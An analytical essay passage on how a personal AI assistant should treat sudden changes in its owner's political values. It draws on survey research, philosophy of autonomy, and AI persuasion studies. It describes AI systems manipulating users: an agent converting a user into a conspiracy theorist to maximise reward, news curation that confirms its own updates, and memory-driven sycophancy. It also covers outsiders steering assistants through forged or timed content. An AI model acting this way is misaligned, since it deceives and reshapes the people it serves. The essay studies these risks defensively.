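They then split the participants at the median on both measures. The 147 people who were in the steadier half on both increasingly relied on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired and taking a shortcut, or working out what they really thought. An AI should probably ignore the change in the first case and adopt it in the second, but the choices would look the same in both cases. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show why a preference changed, and that researchers also need to collect people's reasons.

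The 153 people in the less steady half on both counts kept changing how much weight they gave to each feature, and AI models predicted their choices less accurately. When Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on each person's own answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the steady group. The gap was only 5 points for GPT-2, an early language model that they trained on everyone's answers together, but GPT-2 made more errors than the personal networks for every group. In three of four tests, predictions for the unsteady group also got worse as people made more choices after training.

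Part of the 16-point difference is unavoidable. If someone gives her usual answer to a question only 80% of the time, even a perfect record of that usual answer will be wrong 20% of the time. An assistant that kept updating its record to her latest answer would be wrong more often, because it would sometimes replace her usual answer with an unusual one.

The participants had no medical role and made hypothetical decisions in sessions spread over two weeks at most. People might change more over a year, or less if a real patient's life depended on the choice.

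### From the average to Ruth

Based on the population results, the assistant should assume that a sudden reversal in Ruth's views will probably not last, until it has other evidence. But it shouldn't treat this as certain in her case. About 5% of people did change durably on same-sex marriage, and an assistant that relied only on the general rule would have been wrong about all of them.

A personal AI has far more evidence about its owner than a survey does. Three years of conversations should give it a good idea of her baseline, and it can see how she edits her letters as well as what she says. Suppose her answers typically vary by about a point around her baseline. The average of nine well-spaced answers will typically be within a third of a point of that baseline. A single new answer two points higher would be unusual but could still be chance. Several such answers over a few months would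 be very unlikely unless something had shifted.

This evidence is messier than survey data in other ways. Ruth doesn't answer the same question in the same words each time. The $40 that still goes to the civil-liberties group every month isn't evidence of her current view, because the assistant sends it. Repeated questions can also affect the answers. Kiley and Vaisey discuss the possibility that people in panels form firmer opinions because an interviewer keeps asking, or repeat an old answer to seem consistent. An assistant that asked Ruth about surveillance every week could produce the stability it was trying to measure.

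Observations made after news coverage fades are also better evidence of lasting change than earlier ones. If Ruth is still in favour a year later, when the daily stories about the attack have stopped, her baseline has probably moved. But her answers alone wouldn't show whether she had thought the matter through or just got used to being afraid.

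## When is a change of values the owner's own?

An assistant that acts on Ruth's values has reason to care whether a change in them is reflective, separately from whether it lasts. A change is reflective if the person would endorse it after considering the relevant facts, the opposing arguments and how the change came about.

### Changes that last and changes that deserve to

Ruth's new view would be both lasting and reflective if she read the inquiry's report and the civil-liberties group's reply, admitted that fear first made her think about cameras, and still wanted them two years later. It would be neither if she blurted it out in a bad week and dropped it by the next month. An assistant that waits will get both cases right.

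Waiting can also give the wrong answer. Suppose news of a famine makes Ruth wonder why she gives nothing abroad. She spends a weekend reading arguments on both sides of whether people owe less to those who live far away, and decides they don't. By autumn the famine is out of the news and she still gives nothing abroad. If a friend reminded her of that weekend, she would say she had been right, and feel a little ashamed. She stopped thinking about her conclusion without ever finding a reason against it. An assistant that kept only lasting changes would discard that conclusion, although she had reached it with more care than most of her settled opinions.

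Suppose that after the attack, a lobbying firm circulates forged police logs that seem to show one more camera would have stopped it. Ruth reads them, soon forgets where she read them, and supports cameras for the next ten years. Her view passes any test of persistence, but she would be furious to learn that it came from forged logs.

Spending longer on a question is not a good sign of reflection either. In the kidney experiment, Keswani and colleagues found that people who took longer over the repeated choices answered them slightly less consistently, perhaps because they were torn.

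### What the owner wants to want

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of what makes a desire someone's own in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. Someone who wants a particular desire to move her to act has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

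Harry Frankfurt imagines three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict also wants to abstain and wants to act on that desire instead, so he can truthfully say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. The wanton addict doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

Frankfurt's account works well if Ruth wants a camera on every corner but wishes she were less driven by fear. She is like his unwilling addict, and her assistant shouldn't record the wish for cameras in her profile as a value. The account works less well if she is so frightened that she approves of being frightened. Frankfurt concedes in a footnote that people can form second-order volitions capriciously, without serious thought about what is at stake.

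Gary Watson raised a deeper objection in *Free Agency* (1975). A second-order volition is itself a desire, so it is unclear why it should have more authority than the desire it is about. A third-order desire would face the same question. Frankfurt had already argued that a decisive commitment ends the series, but Watson called this arbitrary. According to Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Frankfurt later admitted that his account of this commitment had been "terribly obscure". Frankfurt's later work, as Scanlon describes it, put more weight on being wholehearted about one's desires, although a frightened person can be wholehearted about theirs too.

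Watson's own proposal is more useful to an assistant. He says a person's values are the principles and ends she would describe, when calm and honest with herself, as making up a good and defensible life. He also notes that some desires influence a person's judgment only while they last, so that she calls what she wants worthwhile and later regrets being influenced. This may have happened to Ruth, and her assistant could find out by seeing what she says when she is calm.

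The same standard applies to Ruth's old view. Watson describes someone whose upbringing left her averse to divorce, although she no longer sees any justification for staying married. Ruth's opposition to cameras could be a similar leftover from her parents' politics. Her three years of donations show that she has held the view for a long time, but not that she would defend it.

### Judgments made in a calm state

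In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls holds that a theory of justice has to fit what he calls considered judgments, the moral judgments people make in conditions where they are likely to judge well. In a passage quoted by Edward, he sets aside judgments that people make with hesitation, "when we are upset or frightened", or when they stand to gain. A person then compares the remaining judgments with general principles and revises either until the two fit together, a state Rawls calls reflective equilibrium.

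An assistant could borrow Rawls's method, although he was not asking which changes are a person's own. It would ignore what Ruth said two days after the attack and check whether wider surveillance fits the judgments she makes when she is calm. It would also be wary if she began to oppose a new road tax the week she bought a second car, because self-interest might explain the change.

But strong feeling sometimes helps people see what matters. The video of George Floyd's murder upset many people who watched it, and being upset may have been part of understanding what was wrong. Calm people can also be confidently wrong. Edward notes that Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath are among the critics of Rawls's instructions on which judgments to set aside.

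Testing a change by its fit with existing judgments also favors old views. If one new judgment conflicts with twenty old ones, dropping the new one is the easiest way to restore the fit. Rawls allows people to revise the old ones instead, but an assistant that scored each change by how well it matched the owner's profile would reject most real changes of mind at the start.

### What the owner would think if she knew more

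Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive repeated and vivid attention to the relevant facts. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses a similar idea from AI research, in which an assistant aims at what a person would prefer if she were better informed, or at what she would come to want if she thought harder.

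This deals well with the forged police logs. If the logs only raised Ruth's estimate of how much cameras improve safety, she will withdraw her support when she learns they are fake.

But if the attack changed how much weight she gives to safety and liberty, she can know everything relevant and still favour the cameras, and no further fact will settle whether the new weights are better than the old ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this genuine value change. It can come from drift, a deliberate choice or a transformative experience, and the new preferences needn't be more informed or rational than the old ones.

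Brandt's demand for vividness causes a further problem. Footage of the victims is accurate and relevant, and if Ruth watched it every evening she might well support any proposed police power. It is hard to say how often she should watch it for her view to count as well informed. The assistant also has to guess what she would think with more information, and it could easily mistake its own opinion for hers.

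### How the owner came to hold the view

Frankfurt's account largely ignores where a desire came from. He says that if someone else deliberately made a willing addict addicted, both of them may be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug. Many philosophers think a person's history matters more than Frankfurt allows. John Christman proposed in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) that a desire is a person's own only if she did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to that process.

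The forged logs fail this test even if the bill is a good one, because Ruth would have objected to the way the firm changed her mind.

However, nobody chooses most of what shapes them. Ruth's parents and teachers influenced her before she could judge the influence, so a strict rule would disqualify nearly all her values. Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, partly solves this problem. They hold that people come to own the mechanism behind their actions by taking responsibility for it, which includes accepting that others may fairly praise or blame them for what they do. By analogy, Ruth could make a view her own later. If she learns that the logs were fake, studies the subject properly and still wants cameras, how she first came to want them no longer matters much.

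It also isn't enough that nobody deceived or manipulated the owner. Honest reporting of the attack could frighten Ruth into a view that she never examines. The terrorists might count as manipulating her, though, since they presumably meant to frighten people.

The definition of a reflective change combines facts, opposing arguments and origins because each criterion misses cases that another one catches. The combined test is demanding, and few of anyone's opinions have been through all three parts, including the opinions already in Ruth's profile.

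### If the senator had said the opposite

Suppose Ruth supports the surveillance bill because her senator endorsed it. One way to examine her support is to ask whether she would still support the bill if he had opposed it. If she would, his endorsement made little difference. If she would have opposed it too, her support depends on him and hardly at all on the bill's contents.

The opinion may still be hers even if she fails this reversed-cue test. She would also fail it with her doctor's advice, and her trust in the doctor or the senator may be well founded. It also matters whether she would be glad to have followed the senator if she knew his reasons. She probably would be if he had changed his mind after reading the bill closely, but probably not if he had changed sides to please a donor who makes cameras.

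The test should be stricter for values than for opinions. Ruth's values should also let her judge the senator's own conduct. If her ranking of security and liberty would change whenever his did, she has no standard of her own on this point. The assistant can therefore record a view she adopted from a party leader as an opinion, as long as the profile notes where it came from. It shouldn't record the view as a value until Ruth has applied it at least once against the leader's advice.

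The test is hard to run on one person, because Ruth hears only one endorsement. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope came close to running it on a group in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019). Donald Trump had taken both sides on several issues, so they could truthfully attribute either position to him, and many Republicans moved toward whichever one they read. The assistant could ask Ruth what she would have thought if the senator had taken the opposite position, but few people like to admit that they would have followed a politician either way. It would get better evidence from what she did the last time the senator took a position she disliked.

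### What people conclude when they deliberate

All of this depends on what Ruth would think after reflection, which nobody can observe directly. Deliberative polls, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, give some idea of what happens when people reflect. The organisers survey a random sample of the public and invite them to spend a weekend together. The participants read briefing material that sets out both sides, discuss the issues in small groups with a moderator, and question experts who disagree. They then take the same survey again.

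The changes can be large. At the first such event, in Manchester in 1994, the share of participants who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57% to 38%. In 2019, more than 500 American voters met in Texas for America in One Room. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before they could apply to live in the country legally fell from about 80% to about 40%. Democratic support for giving every newborn a government savings bond fell from about 60% to about 20%. Most opinions moved less than these. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compared the Texas participants with a control group that stayed at home, so news events that weekend can't explain the difference.

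There is less evidence on how long such changes last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed both groups about a year after the Texas event and found differences in how they voted, which they attribute to greater political engagement. So the weekend had a lasting effect on the participants, but this doesn't show that each new opinion on immigration or savings bonds survived the year. Whether an opinion lasts also doesn't show whether it came from reflection.

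Critics object that people who give up a weekend to discuss policy may differ from those who decline. Participants may pick up on what the organisers seem to hope for, and whoever writes the briefing material has a good deal of influence. Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion among like-minded people tends to make them more extreme, although mixed groups and moderators should reduce that risk. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer studied a citizens' jury on a road through an Australian rainforest. The jurors changed their minds more while learning about the issue than in the discussion that followed.

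That last finding helps a personal AI, which can give its owner something to read far more easily than it can gather a group of strangers. But if a weekend of reading and talking can halve a group's support for a policy, Ruth's opposition to cameras before the attack might not have survived one either, so the assistant can't treat the old entry as her reflective view just because it came first.

### Events that change the person who judges

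So far, Ruth has had some standard by which to judge her new view, but some events change that standard. The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), describes experiences that teach people something they could not have learned in any other way and change what they care about most. Her main real example is having a child. She also imagines choosing whether to become a vampire. Every vampire says that it is wonderful and that no human can understand why, but they are all judging by the values they have as vampires.

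Suppose Ruth was at the station and held a stranger's hand until the ambulance came. She now says she had never understood what safety meant. On reflection, she endorses her new priorities, and they fit her calm judgments because those have changed too. Nobody deceived her. She also knows something she didn't know before, although she can't put it into words that would have convinced her earlier self. She has no neutral standard for deciding whether she has learned something important, as she now believes, or whether the experience has damaged her judgment, as she would have concluded before.

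Richard Pettigrew's answer, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), is to give all of a person's selves some say. A rational choice, as *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) summarises him, should follow a weighted combination of her past, present and future values. In the earlier example, with the safety benefit of cameras at 4, Ruth's support was −1.4 under her old weights and 0.4 under her new ones. Take these as her past and present selves' scores for the bill. Say that she is equally likely to keep her new weights or to return to her old ones, so her future self gives it −0.5 on average. If the past counts for 0.2, the present for 0.5 and the future for 0.3, the total is

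0.2 × (−1.4) + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × (−0.5) = −0.23

and the assistant should not support the bill for her. If the present counts for 0.8 and the other two for 0.1 each, the total is 0.13 and it should. The method makes the disagreement precise, but the answer depends on weights that someone has to choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that a person is more than a series of separate selves to average over.

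Ruth's future self also depends partly on what the assistant does. If it chooses her news so that she is certain to keep her new weights, her future self gives the bill 0.4. The first calculation then comes out at 0.04 instead of −0.23, so the assistant has changed the answer from no to yes by changing Ruth.

### An assistant that can change what it serves

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a general model of this problem. In the standard mathematical model of an AI agent, the agent's actions change the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores the result. The paper adds the person's state of mind, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the world. The same action can therefore get a different score depending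 on which θ's reward function is used.

In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Ordinary Bob never wants to see them, but if he does see them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who always wants more. Suppose the AI tries to please Bob as he is at each moment. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because ordinary Bob hates it, but each later one scores +100. Over three steps the total is +100, so the AI does best by converting him.

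Letting the original Bob do all the scoring prevents this, but it fails if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist. The AI then reinforces his conspiracy theories, and if he ever sees that they are wrong, it pulls him back to them. In another example, adapted from Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his original ambition turns him into a poet and keeps encouraging him, however miserable he is.

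Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for whose evaluation should count.

| Rule | Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final | The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection to being changed |
| Initial | The person at the start | Can block growth, and can still push her into a life she hates |
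| Natural shifts | The person as she would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping her develop further, and can still allow harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how she develops | May leave the AI almost nothing to do |
| Myopic | The person at the next step only | Still permits quick tricks such as clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
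| Privileged | One version of her, chosen as the correct one | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every version she could become, each of which must do at least as well as with no AI | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Carroll and colleagues use very simple examples to prove that every rule either leads to unwanted influence in some case or is too cautious to be useful. The examples show that each failure is possible, but not how common it is. An assistant that updates at once whenever Ruth speaks resembles the real-time rule, and one that never updates in response to an event resembles the initial rule, so both have these problems if they also influence her.

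They also point out that Bob's story can be retold with the same numbers so that the influence seems welcome. In this version, the AI introduces him to exercise, which he hates until he has tried it. The mathematics is identical, yet most people would judge the two cases differently. A formula that uses only the scores can't distinguish corruption from growth, so the assistant also has to consider the content of a change and how it came about. The model's reward functions also don't directly score the move from one state of mind to another, so Bob has no explicit way to say which kinds of change he would welcome. Expressing such preferences is close to what Frankfurt's second-order desires are for.

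### Layers and limits

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to include such wishes in the model. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. They then limit how the AI may serve a person. It should not create conflict between her layers, make her factual beliefs less accurate, or narrow her options while it is unsure what she wants. It should also keep its influence on her preferences small and slow, and lead to a course of events she would endorse in retrospect.

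The layers are useful for Ruth's profile because they separate four things: wanting to see a police officer on the platform this week, supporting the bill, thinking of herself as a civil libertarian, and caring about liberty. The attack could change the first two without changing the others.

A thoroughly manipulated Ruth would still meet the requirement that she endorse the outcome, because Kanwal and Tran judge endorsement by the person's preferences at the end of the period. The limit on influence therefore has to rule out that case. It caps how far her preferences with the assistant can differ, both in total and at any one time, from those she would have developed under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. The attack happens in both versions, so its direct effect on her largely cancels out, leaving the assistant's effect. The limit could restrain an assistant that keeps choosing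 stories about threats, but it can't be used to decide whether Ruth's own reaction to the attack should be included in her profile.

Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD because doing nothing always satisfies it. Their own limits avoid this problem only if someone sets them sensibly, and Kanwal and Tran do not specify the baseline or any of the thresholds. They also accept that a no-intervention baseline is a poor guide when a person is already on a harmful path, such as addiction.

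Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have an AI aim at what a good assistant would do, rather than at preferences. They suggest that a good assistant lets a person's values grow through exploration, reflection, choice or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. Including drift is surprising because it involves no reflection. But people are entitled to change without being able to defend it, and Ruth shouldn't have to justify her change before her assistant will write the letter she asks for. Whether her change is reflective matters more when the assistant goes beyond what she said, for example by taking her remark about the police as a reason to support cameras in schools.

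## Who could exploit an AI that updates on the news?

Most persuasion fades, so the lobbying firm that forged the police logs would normally have to reach Ruth again before the next vote or donation. If her assistant updates her values at once, the firm only has to change her mind for an evening, because the assistant stores the new view and acts on it for months.

Suppose a campaign briefly persuades 1,000 owners like Ruth. If 50 of them care enough to send $40 that week, the campaign raises $2,000. If all 1,000 have assistants that redirect $40 a month to it, and nobody notices for six months, it raises $240,000. The extra money comes from owners who would have agreed but given nothing, and from owners who would have stopped agreeing.

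The numbers above are invented, but experiments have found a gap between changing people's opinions and getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to persuade UK adults to sign real petitions, in two experiments with 14,779 people in total. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were no better than the others at getting signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who already supported it. A campaign therefore has to change people's opinions and then get them to act, and an assistant that acts on its owner's every new opinion does the second step for the campaign.

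The effect of persuasion on donations can fade too. In one experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, an AI persuaded people to give about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than a comparison group gave. About four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision. If an assistant had turned the first gift into a monthly one, its owner would still have been paying at that point.

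### Ways to steer an update

Timing is probably the easiest method. A group that wants the surveillance bill passed can hold back a true report about an old attack and publish it three days before the vote. Campaigns already time their messages, since an ad works best just before an election. Fast-updating assistants would send their letters in time for the vote and keep donating after it. Staging an event is riskier, but it needn't be large. A few people who provoke a fight on camera may be enough to fill a day's news.

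False reports have become easy to make. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* argues that AI mostly helps actors with few resources produce more material, and that durably changing public opinion at scale will remain difficult. This is less reassuring about assistants than about people, because a forger who can get a one-day opinion written into a profile doesn't need a durable one. Exposing the forgery may not undo the damage. Ruth might drop her view the same day, but an entry that reads "puts security before privacy" doesn't mention the police logs, so the assistant has no cue to delete it.

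Saturation coverage can have a similar effect without anybody lying. A broadcaster that covers the attack for two weeks may only want viewers. But if Ruth's assistant notes that she follows terrorism news, it keeps including the broadcaster's stories in her morning news after most people have lost interest.

A party leader who calls for new police powers within hours of an attack normally has to keep making the case for them. If his supporters' AI assistants record his position as one of their owners' values, he gets letters and donations without further effort. He might come to regret this if he changes his mind, because the assistants could keep lobbying for his old position.

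The company behind the assistant can steer it as well. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball, according to *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). Those claims were easy to notice, but it would be much harder for Ruth to notice that her dozen morning stories leaned slightly toward a policy the company favours, or toward whatever kept her reading.

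### How persuasive AI is when it tries

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, with 76,977 responses from UK adults who each talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved agreement by about 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

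Giving the AI information about the person added only 0.43 points. This suggests that Ruth's profile would not make her assistant much more persuasive, although the experiments used a person's opinion, her reasons for it and some demographic facts, far less than three years of conversations would provide. Filling the conversation with factual claims increased persuasion the most. The most persuasive combination of model and methods had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

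People don't seem to notice false claims. In the 18,978 conversations analysed in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had made things up. The AI was also 4.6 points more persuasive than elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. This advantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters. Most of the AI's persuasive effect had faded five to ten months later.

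*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that short discussions with a chatbot made people judge some acts more harshly or more leniently, and that these changes had grown slightly larger at least two weeks later. An assistant that updates quickly could record these changes within two weeks, although that is too short a time to show that anyone's values had changed permanently.

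### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In all of these experiments, people agreed to talk about a subject the researchers had chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested what happens without that agreement. They built an assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. At the end, some of those who had used the normal version had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

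The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, which is barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics to discuss, but 40% of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw basic income mentioned. Even for those who did receive the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, so a passing remark seems to persuade much less than a conversation.

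The comparison slightly favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, before it could fade. Among people whose chats had offered an opening for the subject in the previous 24 hours, the hidden version's effect was 0.099, though this figure is less certain because these people weren't chosen at random. An assistant that updates at once would record opinions before such effects fade.

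Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, and for ordinary chatbot use this seems right. Only 0.3% of conversations on their platform concerned immigration and 0.7% the war in Iran. Their participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week and knew they might meet persuasive material, so real users might encounter even less of it. Participants in the hidden-persuasion group also rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. That would limit a company's influence further, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people are harder to persuade when they think the AI is politically biased.

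Ruth's situation differs in two ways. Major events make people talk about politics, as the rise in election conversations with Claude before the midterms showed. And her assistant can raise subjects itself, because it gives her twelve news stories every morning. The experiment gave everyone the same added story, so it can't show what a slanted selection would do. Velez and colleagues say that methods that draw on biased sources could have larger effects than those they found.

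### What the models could read in Japan

Outsiders can also influence an assistant through what it reads. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, studied this during the campaign for Japan's election of February 8, 2026. They wrote 36,300 requests from imaginary voters and sent them to five AI models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, all with web search turned on. Each request gave the voter's sex and region and whether they lived in a city. Most also gave the voter's opinion on one issue, such as nuclear power or defence spending. The models had to recommend one of eleven parties.

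A single stated opinion decided most of the answers. On the issues that mattered most, stating a position changed the chance of a particular recommendation by 50 to 98 percentage points, while demographic details changed it by at most 7. The models mostly told voters with left-wing opinions to support the Japanese Communist Party, although two smaller parties held equally left-wing positions on several of the issues. Four more powerful models showed the same pattern in March.

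Miyazaki and Hall think this happened because of what the models could read. The Communist Party publishes its newspaper, Akahata, on a free website, while major Japanese newspapers have tried to block AI companies' software from their sites. The party's site was among the sources the models cited most. When asked to sort web pages into journalism and public relations, the models also labelled some party pages as journalism. It is debatable whether that was a mistake in Akahata's case, since it looks and reads like any other newspaper.

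This is a plausible explanation, but the study doesn't prove it. The researchers recorded which sites the models cited, but didn't test what the models would have recommended with access to every newspaper. The two versions of xAI's Grok cited national newspapers more than any other kind of source, yet they were among the most likely to recommend the Communists. The voters were imaginary, and nobody measured whether such advice changes votes.

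Skewed advice can be better than none. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), Google's Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of a sample of German voters, while a model built by experts recommended it to 19%. Even so, following Gemini's advice would have moved just over half of the voters to a party closer to their own views than the one they had voted for, and about 12% to one further away.

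For an assistant that interprets events, the Japanese result matters most in the first hours after the attack, when the bill's sponsors and the camera manufacturer will publish free statements but the newspapers with reporters at the station may block AI. If the assistant reads only the open sources, it may conclude that missing cameras were the problem, tell Ruth so, and then treat her agreement as her own view. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) predicts that political actors will start writing for AI systems. Because a single stated opinion was enough to change a recommendation, one wrong entry in Ruth's profile could change whom her assistant tells her to vote for.

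### How an update can confirm itself

An assistant can also mislead itself without anyone exploiting it. Ruth says she wants more surveillance, and the assistant changes her profile. It then picks news to match the new profile, so she sees more stories about threats. A month later it checks what she says and reads, finds that she is still worried about threats, and concludes that it was right to update.

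Suppose Ruth's usual answer is 2 on a five-point scale of support for surveillance, and the attack raises it to 4. With a balanced selection of news, the attack's effect halves every month, so her monthly answers are 4, 3, 2.5 and 2.25. Now suppose the assistant sets her profile to her latest answer each month, and news chosen to match the profile raises her next answer by half the distance between the profile and her usual 2. After one month, the attack still adds 1 point and the news adds another, so she answers 4 again. Her monthly answers are now 4, 4, 3.5 and 3. The assistant causes half of the remaining change in her second answer, even though that answer looks like proof that her view has lasted.

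If the news has only a fifth of that influence, the answers are 4, 3.2, 2.6 and 2.3, and the loop has little effect. The weak results for hidden persuasion suggest the smaller figure is closer. But a whole news diet probably has more influence than a passing remark, as the experiment that paid Fox News viewers to watch CNN suggests.

The loop can work even if the news doesn't change Ruth's mind. Suppose she opens six of her twelve stories each morning, roughly at random. When two of the twelve are about threats, she reads one of them on average. When the assistant raises the number of threat stories to nine, she reads four or five. An assistant that infers her interests from what she opens would detect a large change caused entirely by its own selection.

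Researchers have tested several parts of this loop separately. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), 266 people considered controversial topics, and most of these people did so by debating a chatbot. They hardly changed their opinions, but the chatbot moved toward theirs, and it moved further when it had personal information about them. An assistant that drifts toward Ruth's views in this way would give her less and less reason to reconsider them.

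Memory seems to make chatbots more agreeable. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of ordinary chats from 38 American students and compared how models gave personal advice with and without a profile based on those chats. With the profile, overly agreeable answers increased by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, but GPT 5.1 showed no significant change, so developers may be able to fix this. Political explanations matched a student's views more closely only when the model had guessed those views correctly. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that models deferred more to users' mistaken beliefs when they worked from extracted memories than when they had the full chat history, possibly because a short note records the belief without the doubts around it.

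*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show why an adviser might behave like this. The AI in the model has more information than the person it advises, and its objective includes both accuracy and how well off she feels, so it slants its advice toward what she would like to believe. People who expect the slant can correct for it but still learn less, while those who don't expect it mistake it for information. Egorov and Sonin find that the distortion does the most harm when a person's political preferences and factual beliefs conflict. Ruth may be in that position just after the attack, if she wants cameras to be the answer but still doubts that they work.

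### Millions of updates on the same day

Nobody has observed millions of assistants updating after the same event, so this risk is hypothetical. Suppose a million Americans have assistants like Ruth's, and a tenth of the assistants react to an attack in the same way that evening. If each moves $40 a month, together they move $4 million a month. If each sends a letter to its owner's representative, the average member of the House receives about 230. Members may conclude that voters have changed their minds and vote accordingly. Journalists may report the surge, and the assistants will then read those reports.

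People also react together, but at different speeds and with different mistakes. Suppose each assistant has a one in ten chance of misreading its owner. If the errors are independent, about 100 of every 1,000 assistants will be wrong. If all 1,000 run on the same model and read the same web page, there could be a one in ten chance that all of them are wrong at once. The average number of errors is the same, but only the second case can swing a vote. It also gives a manipulator a reason to put a lot of effort into one page.

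The Japanese study is the closest thing to evidence, since models from three competing companies converged on the same party, but they did so for voters with similar opinions. Owners have a wider range of opinions, and after the attack on Iran, Republicans and Democrats moved in opposite directions. Simultaneous updates might therefore push the parties apart without changing the national total much.

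### People are manipulable without AI

None of this is new. Voters followed their parties and frightened people wrote angry letters long before anyone had an assistant. An assistant might even help, because it doesn't panic and could check whether any other source confirms the police logs before Ruth has finished reading them.

But being slow and a little lazy gives people some protection. To act on her new view without an assistant, Ruth would have to find the campaign's website, cancel one donation, set up another and write to her representative. Many people who change their minds for a week never get that far. An assistant removes this delay, and the donations then continue without her deciding anything further.

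Delegation also makes the assistant a target. A campaign used to have to persuade Ruth herself, but now it can write a page that only her assistant reads and change how the assistant interprets what she said without changing her mind. LSE's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) describes research by Chris Anderson and Elena Pro on when AI supports citizens' judgment and when it replaces it. Ruth's assistant supports her judgment if it shows her both sides' claims about the cameras, but replaces it if it reads the claims and moves her money.

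Slow updates can benefit outsiders too. The civil-liberties group keeps receiving $40 a month from Ruth while her assistant doubts that she has changed her mind.

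## What does it cost to update slowly?

If Ruth has really changed her mind, an assistant that updates slowly will keep acting on views she no longer holds. She may not suspect this, because she has told it what she thinks now.

### The owner's present authority

Ruth is entitled to run her own affairs, and she can only run them with the views she has now. If she asked her accountant to stop a payment, he wouldn't keep making it just because she had felt differently a month earlier. An assistant that knows her new view but keeps acting on the old one seems to overrule her.

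*Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall, 2024) discusses when the former values of a person with dementia should count. Franklin-Hall starts from the point that we don't ordinarily consult what people used to care about when we ask what is good for them now. In one imaginary case, Ms. Bell has fairly advanced dementia and happily gives away heirlooms she once wanted to keep in the family. On his account, her old wish can still count if she can no longer understand what she valued and why. But if she understands her old value and has dropped it anyway, she has revised it, and it has no further claim on her. Ruth can explain why she used to oppose cameras, so on this account her old opposition has no further claim on her either.

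Franklin-Hall is also sympathetic to Ronald Dworkin's idea that a good thing does little for a person unless she sees some value in it herself. If Ruth has come to oppose a cause, a gift to it does not benefit her merely because it would have pleased her last year. Hedden goes further in *Reasons without Persons*, arguing that a person's past attitudes have no special role in what it is rational for her to do now, which would give her earlier self no more authority over her than another person has.

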